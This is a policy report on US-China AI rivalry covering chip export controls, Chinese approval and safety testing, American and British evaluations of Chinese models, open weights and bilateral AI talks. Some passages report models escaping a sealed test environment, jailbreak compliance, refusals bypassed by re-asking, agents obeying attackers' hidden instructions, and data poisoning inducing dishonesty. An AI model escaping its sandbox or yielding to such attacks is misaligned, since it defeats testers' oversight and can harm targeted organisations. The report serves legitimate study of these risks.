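The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get about 24% of their AI computing power by renting it abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The share from renting is about a fifth in ChinaTalk's model and about 30% according to Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm.

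The chips' capability matters more than their share, and the rented ones are newer and sit in larger clusters than most of China's domestic chips. When ChinaTalk counts only computing suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

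Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know the totals have reason to hide them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. Applying the Institute for Progress's 22% to the 4.6 million H100 equivalents that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives for China produces a similar number. The two estimates count different things and may share some evidence, so their agreement is only weak support for either.

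Court cases show that individual smuggling schemes can be very large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that on 3 December he told a Senate committee he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

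The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). BIS did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then, Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The company says its business is lawful. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Singapore and Malaysia have also opened investigations.

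BIS had eight export control officers at embassies worldwide in 2025, with only one for the whole of Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. More visits will help only if the officers can identify the equipment they inspect. In December 2025 an officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check on some Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy machines with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China.

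Renting is easier to police than smuggling, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town can't be hidden. Three centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But if the new rule stops operators from renting legally to Chinese customers and they can't find other tenants, some may be tempted to smuggle their chips into China.

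### Why few H200s have reached China

The January rule led to many export licences. House of Representatives data show that the administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. It is unclear how many arrived. Nvidia has confirmed it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences, and Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 of these chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

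Chinese companies do want the H200. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of them for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where they wouldn't need Beijing's permission to import them. BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that these chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent in total.

American controls therefore explain only part of the shortage inside China. Washington restricts the best chips, and Beijing restricts some of the chips Washington allows because it wants companies to buy Chinese ones.

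### What China can make, and what its developers say

Chinese companies can design good AI chips, but Chinese factories can't yet make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total output in 2026, measured in computing power, will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews, which also names memory as a bottleneck. The Straits Times reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

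Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals a leading Nvidia system on some measures but costs $8 million, too much for most start-ups. It also uses more chips, which are scarce.

Statements by Chinese developers also support this. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's model. Alibaba's chief executive said the next day that the company might scale back its data centre plans. Both were speaking on earnings calls, and their remarks deserve some weight because executives are usually reluctant to tell investors that products will be late.

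The evidence about smaller developers comes from unnamed people. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, originally expected in November. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu was already late a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain the whole delay.

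Some companies reacted to the rule at once. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian centre that was to serve ByteDance. These early signs come from a period when nobody knew which licences BIS would grant.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

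ChinaTalk has estimated how long the remote access rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier computing. For every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule actually stops, the estimated delay by the end of 2028 is a little over a month, so stopping half would delay them by five or six months. The result depends heavily on enforcement, which is the largest unknown in the model.

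Delaying China's access to computing doesn't delay its AI models by the same amount. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing, partly through efficient methods and partly, American companies say, through distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the American advantage in computing at about 16 to 1. More computing helps, but this advantage has given American developers only a modest lead.

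Huang and other critics argue that the controls do lasting harm to American interests. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, their money goes to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can use it to improve. Trump has made a similar point about less advanced chips, saying "selling the other chips is a good thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A Chinese government adviser told The Straits Times that his side saw the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". Huawei has since said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

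Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) allows a rough test of this argument. It projects the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies in 2030 under two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s.

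| Ratio of US to Chinese computing in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China's production grows at the same rate under strict and looser controls, strict controls leave the United States further ahead, whether that growth is slow or fast. Critics argue that strict controls would make production grow faster. If they are right, the comparison is between looser controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and both give a US lead of 5 to 1. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead in the meantime. Rhodium expects the ratio to peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 under looser controls, compared with 12 to 1 that year under strict ones. The disadvantage of strict controls would come after 2030, when China would have a stronger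 chip industry and be harder to pressure.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 further weakens the critics' case. Washington offered to sell a good chip, and Beijing held back shipments to protect demand for Chinese products. That suggests China would pursue self-reliance even if the United States relaxed the controls, although it might move more slowly and its companies might resist more. It also means Washington alone can no longer decide whether China stays dependent on American chips.

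How fast China can expand its chip production depends largely on its access to chipmaking machines, most of which come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If these countries ban sales of chips to China but not sales of the machines, Chinese buyers have to rely on domestic manufacturers, which can still get the equipment to supply them. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to tighten their controls on the machines.

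The controls will probably slow Chinese developers for the next year or two, mainly by limiting large training runs. The effect will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt to its hardware. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

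## How does China test its own models, and who else tests them?

A Chinese company needs its government's approval before it can offer a new model to the public in mainland China. The review deals mainly with political and other sensitive content. Chinese institutes also test models for hacking ability, deception and other dangers, but no law requires developers to pass those tests. Much of the public evidence on the dangers of Chinese models comes from the American and British institutes, which could examine most of the models closely because the developers had published the weights. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that could end this access for the strongest models.

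### Approval before launch

Most of the binding rules are in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch if its service could influence public opinion, as any general chatbot could. The company first carries out a security assessment or hires a firm to do so, then sends the results to the administration's provincial office with its list of blocked keywords, test questions and rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials try the model themselves before the national office decides.

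24.kg, a Kyrgyz news site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives two numerical targets for the company that took effect in November 2025. At least 96% of the training material must be safe, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions meant to provoke a harmful answer. Unsafe material includes calls to overthrow the state, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images. Reviewers check a random sample of the training material, and a sample of 4,000 items can pass with up to 160 unsafe ones.

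These targets come from a national standard that is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would have little chance of launching. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped write the requirements.

A high refusal rate shows little about a model's skills. A model could refuse every question about overthrowing the Communist Party and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

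The rules also give providers duties over their training data and how people label it, and the regulator can inspect both, along with the algorithms. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies have these duties as providers of a public service, but that regulators can still look into how the underlying model was trained. Such inspections are closer to an audit than to the embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei has proposed.

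After the launch, the company must keep policing content, protect users and label AI-generated material. A company that uses a model only internally, or sells it only abroad, has no public service in mainland China to file. Companies that only publish weights may not have one either. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chatbots in China, which do need approval. But approval of a chatbot with filters does not show how the weights will behave without them on someone else's computer.

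### Guidance on self-improvement, deception and escape

The dangers that the standards committee TC260 names in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 include models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves or their successors more capable. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training.

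American laboratories worry about the same things. But because the framework isn't binding, no outside evaluator can use it to demand continuing access to training. In July 2026 TC260 issued a practice guide on the safe use of AI agents, and on 18 September it began consulting on another about developing them. Neither guide is a mandatory national standard.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. Zhang said China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

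This could change fairly quickly. The content targets began as a TC260 technical document in 2024 and became a national standard a year later. The committee could do the same with tests for escape or deception. In early November 2026, an official at China's main economic planning agency said the country intended to build security measures into the development process.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that China could easily adapt its content review to restrict models for safety reasons. China has the legal process to do this, and American officials have nothing as formal. But checking whether a chatbot refuses political questions takes different skills from checking whether an agent can attack a power grid, and the filing comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

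Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing has tended to loosen its control of technology when it felt behind and tighten it when it felt strong. By that pattern, the success of Chinese models should bring more control. But the economy was weak when they wrote, which favored looser control, and they thought this made Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict.

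### What Chinese institutes and companies test

The most ambitious Chinese work on the risks of frontier AI comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. The framework sets "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are specific threats that could lead to them. To judge a threat, testers consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. For example, a model that can write code for cyberattacks is more worrying as an agent with internet access than as an isolated chatbot.

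The laboratory has used the framework to test models from several countries. In the first round, in July 2025, it found that no model had crossed a red line but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. It could not rule out the same for biology and chemistry.

The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas: hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their hacking benchmark. They found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, and that contaminating only 1% to 5% of a model's training data could make it dishonest, even on subjects unrelated to that data. They also studied how agents' behaviour can go wrong as the agents add to their own memory and tools.

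The UK Institute does the same kind of research on a similar list of dangers, but it often gets American models before release and can warn the developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory can publish a worrying result, but it can't delay another company's launch.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, has closer ties to the companies. It has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and recruits participants through an industry alliance. In July 2025 it published risk grades for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), as part of its work on models that write code. It rated one "controllable", three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a customer can't easily use them to avoid the worst models.

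CAICT and the financial company Ant Group also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6% of these passages. Testing only the final answer could miss this. CAICT invited companies to sign up for a new round in June and July 2026, with certificates for those it assessed.

The China AI Safety and Development Association links several of these bodies, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. It debuted internationally at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It mainly represents Chinese AI safety research abroad and advises the government at home, and it leaves most testing to its members. That makes it an imperfect counterpart to the UK Institute, which has its own testers and computing power.

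In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments that covered red-teaming and safety teams. The test results that companies publish are uneven. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported coding scores and compared the model with Anthropic's best. The US Center noted that the company had reported no benchmark results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, though it may well have run such tests privately. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, for its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August.

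### American and British tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the US Center to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The Center has since published assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the last jointly with the UK Institute. The selection below shows how much the gap varies.

| Chinese model | Test | Its score | Best American score in the comparison |
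|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 40% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Stanford maths contest | 93% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stanford maths contest | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | Stanford maths contest | 98% | 99% |
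| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Browser attacks (ExploitBench) | 32% | 76% (average of the top models) |

Chinese models have nearly caught up on contest maths, where scores are now so high that the test can barely separate the models, but they remain far behind at hacking. The DeepSeek hacking score is an estimate from part of the test, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The table's last figure comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which notes that the institutes did not name the American models whose scores they averaged.

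Kimi K3's average score in the joint test also hides its most important difference from the best American models. ExploitBench awards points for each stage of an attack, and K3 earned nearly a third of them. But it did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on about 20. The two institutes also ran K3 on the 32-step simulated attack that the UK Institute had used on Mythos Preview. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top American models.

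K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is far from showing that K3 could break into a bank's network. It is still serious, because anyone could soon download the model's weights.

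The UK Institute had tested two other Chinese models on its own, using 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. Both did worse on the long attack. The UK Institute considers the long-attack result weaker evidence, partly because a model can stall from poor planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill. It also thinks it slightly underestimated both models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

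Safeguards have improved at some companies and hardly at all at others. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in the US Center's tests. But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused British testers only occasionally, and they got past its refusals by asking again. K3 attempted all the hacking work in the joint test despite its safeguards.

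The US Center used to measure political bias as well. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement. The bias is probably a side effect of China's approval system, which pushes companies to train their models on what regulators will accept.

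### How neutral are the American tests?

The US Center belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American technology. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader in Beijing, or in a third country choosing between suppliers, therefore has good reason to ask whether the Center would have published a result that embarrassed American companies.

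The most obvious possible source of bias is the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, but the US Center put it eight months behind. The Center said in its evaluation that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. Two of the nine were private. Like GLM-5.2, V4 Pro was much further behind GPT-5.5 on the Center's private software test than on the public one.

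Private questions make the score harder to inflate but also harder to check, because DeepSeek can't rerun a test it has never seen. The Center partly made up for this by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a public science test, which showed that it had set the model up properly. Similarly, it tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommended for maths. Without that prompt, the model's maths scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

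The comparison of safeguards is easier to criticise. For GLM-5.2, the Center tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' outer filters switched on, but ran the Chinese model from its weights alone, without any extra filters Z.ai uses on its own service. The Center acknowledged that tests of the company's API might give different results. Its method is right for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it is a poor guide to the safeguards Z.ai's own customers encounter.

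The Center has published some results that favour Chinese models. It reported Kimi K2 Thinking's top score on the Stanford contest, and by the spring of 2026 it had found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. A year earlier, in 2025, it had found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, and Lutnick's department put that finding in a headline.

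Britain's institute, which has its own tasks and staff, also found the Chinese models behind. This gives the finding some outside support, though Britain isn't neutral, because it is an American ally and its institute depends on American developers for access. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, and argues that American fears of losing the lead have not eased accordingly.

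The Center's omissions may be a bigger problem than its scoring. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why the Center had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda, which the AI Action Plan specifically calls for. Khanna also asked about reports that officials had blocked the Center from publishing some assessments. If officials can choose which findings to publish, the published ones may be accurate but still misleading.

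### What open weights allow

Because the US Center ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the tests. Any university or security firm with enough computing power could also run the model and check the Center's results, at least on the public benchmarks.

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research firm, ran Kimi K3 in a hacking test that the UK Institute had developed. The model escaped the sealed environment and reached information it was not supposed to have, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. The researchers warned that other strong models could probably escape the same way, so the test revealed a weakness in the British tool as well as in the Chinese model.

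Open weights also allow deeper tests that an API rules out, such as studying a model's internal workings, and they let testers recheck old results, because the model stays the same after the company releases a new one.

The K3 evaluation shows what testers can do without a model's weights. The American and British institutes tested K3 between its launch on 16 July and the release of its weights, planned for 27 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only selected tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. The Center had used nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK Institute said it would test K3 fully once the weights were out, but its blog had listed no such results by 26 October.

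The same openness helps attackers. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Will the best Chinese models stay open?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous". Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* was more cautious, noting that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed, apparently for business reasons, and that nobody knew whether the limits would take effect.

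On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but in the same speech he warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

Draft rules followed on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

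- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- it is among the world's top ten on a recognised ranking.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. But K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second threshold, as do three models from Baidu and Alibaba. The third is vague enough to cover many more, because the rankings can be for overall performance, a particular skill, safety or even how often people use a model. The ministries also proposed an outright ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

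The draft would not affect weights that are already public. Access through apps and APIs would also stay outside the controls, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Together with the filing rules, the draft would treat the same model very differently depending on how the company released it.

| How the company releases a large new model | Filing before launch | Export licence under the draft |
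|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the public in mainland China | Yes | No |
| API for foreign customers only | No | No |
| Weights that anyone can download | Unclear | Probably, if the model meets a threshold |

This is uncertain because the draft was written around sales and licences to a known foreign recipient, and an upload to a public website has no named buyer. However, the ministries required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, and the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases. The consultation closed on 15 November.

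Companies have acted before the final version. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, midway through the consultation.

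Moonshot's approach could keep strong models open at lower risk if the limits last, though they may not. In October the UK Institute reported on open-weight biology models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. Outsiders can test whether further training also undoes the limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they have the weights.

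Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop the flow of open models but is not yet using it. This reading fits what the companies have done so far. The most likely result is that the best models will be closed or delayed, while slightly weaker ones will still be free to download.

Keeping the weights of the best models private would make them harder to misuse, which foreign governments worried about hackers should welcome. But their testers would have to work through an API, where the developer can see their questions, block their accounts and replace the model without telling them. To test a version without filters, they would need an agreement with the Chinese company like those the UK Institute has with OpenAI and Anthropic. If they wanted a copy of the weights, the company would probably also need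 a licence from the Chinese government.

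## What have the US and China agreed on AI risk, and what divides them?

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI in writing. In 2024 both governments said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Everything more ambitious, including an exchange on how to test models before release, comes from remarks by President Trump or his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

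### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The two governments published separate summaries and made no joint commitments.

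Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought loss of control seemed rather abstract to them, because China was concentrating on practical uses of AI while American companies raced to build systems that could do any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese developers are uninterested in such systems or unaware of the risks. He says they are behind because they lack computing power.

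China's position has changed since the Geneva talks, at least in its published documents. TC260's safety framework now covers deception and escape, which is close to what the Americans were trying to discuss in Geneva.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. This is the most specific limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

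The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks. He says the team showed little interest until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

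### The dialogue and the incident channel

Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided how formal it should be. The following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Officials gave few details over the summer.

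The first round took place in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. So the officials in charge of AI risk also negotiate tariffs. They are senior enough to get decisions made, but they are not specialists, and a trade dispute could easily disrupt their work on AI.

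Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" for warning each other. They had not yet agreed what the warnings should cover, and would next discuss protocols so that they could "agree on what the leading AI dangers are", as quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His examples of dangers were uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any government.

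Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House later that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list of results as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House published its own as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes the White House list in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

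| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
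| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it line by line. The obvious difference is the name. Trump later said Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Chinese official texts still use "AI". Since the American term covers the same systems, the difference in name shouldn't affect what the channel is for.

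The Chinese list also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither text explains how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel, so it isn't clear which channel an official should use if an AI agent broke into a military network.

The two leaders also described the purpose of cooperation differently. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported that Xi said the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in Japanese that Guo repeated on 28 September that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and would also keep talking to Washington. Trump has rejected any global regulator, so the bilateral talks are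 the one forum that suits both governments.

### What Bessent said about testing

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that in the next round the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped for a similar exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

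Bessent presumably chose his words with care, since these were prepared remarks. But he stated an expectation rather than an agreement, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing. Bessent also offered much less than the American and British institutes do for each other. Best practices are methods, such as how to set up a test or keep logs that others can check, and officials could exchange them on paper without sharing models or test results.

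Even that would be new, because China is outside the international testing network. The two countries would first have to explain to each other what they mean by pre-release testing, because China's review mainly covers sensitive content and the American one covers hacking. American officials would also find it awkward to tell Beijing about a framework they haven't shown their own public.

There is no public sign that the United States and China have exchanged testing methods. In September they discussed AI's risks and benefits in general terms. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the next round was due on 27 November, and officials had held several discussions about its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead or covered testing.

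It is also unclear who would do the technical work. The US Center is the natural American choice, but it is part of the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury. The China AI Safety and Development Association could arrange the contacts on the Chinese side, but a useful exchange would also need people from its member organizations that run the tests, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

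Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting also said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. The summary listed no specific measures for doing so.

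The Americans made the more specific claims after they got home. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," Trump told reporters on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Trump's other remarks that week don't clear this up. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump and Xi both wanted regulations. But at the APEC summit Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed with Xi but not rules from an international body, which would be consistent, but nobody in the administration has set out that position.

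Bessent told CNBC the same day that the two presidents had also reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign, which few governments would let a machine give anyway.

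The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the idea was good but needed to specify clearly which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Lima statement covers much less, but China confirmed it in writing, so for now it is the better guide to what both governments accept.

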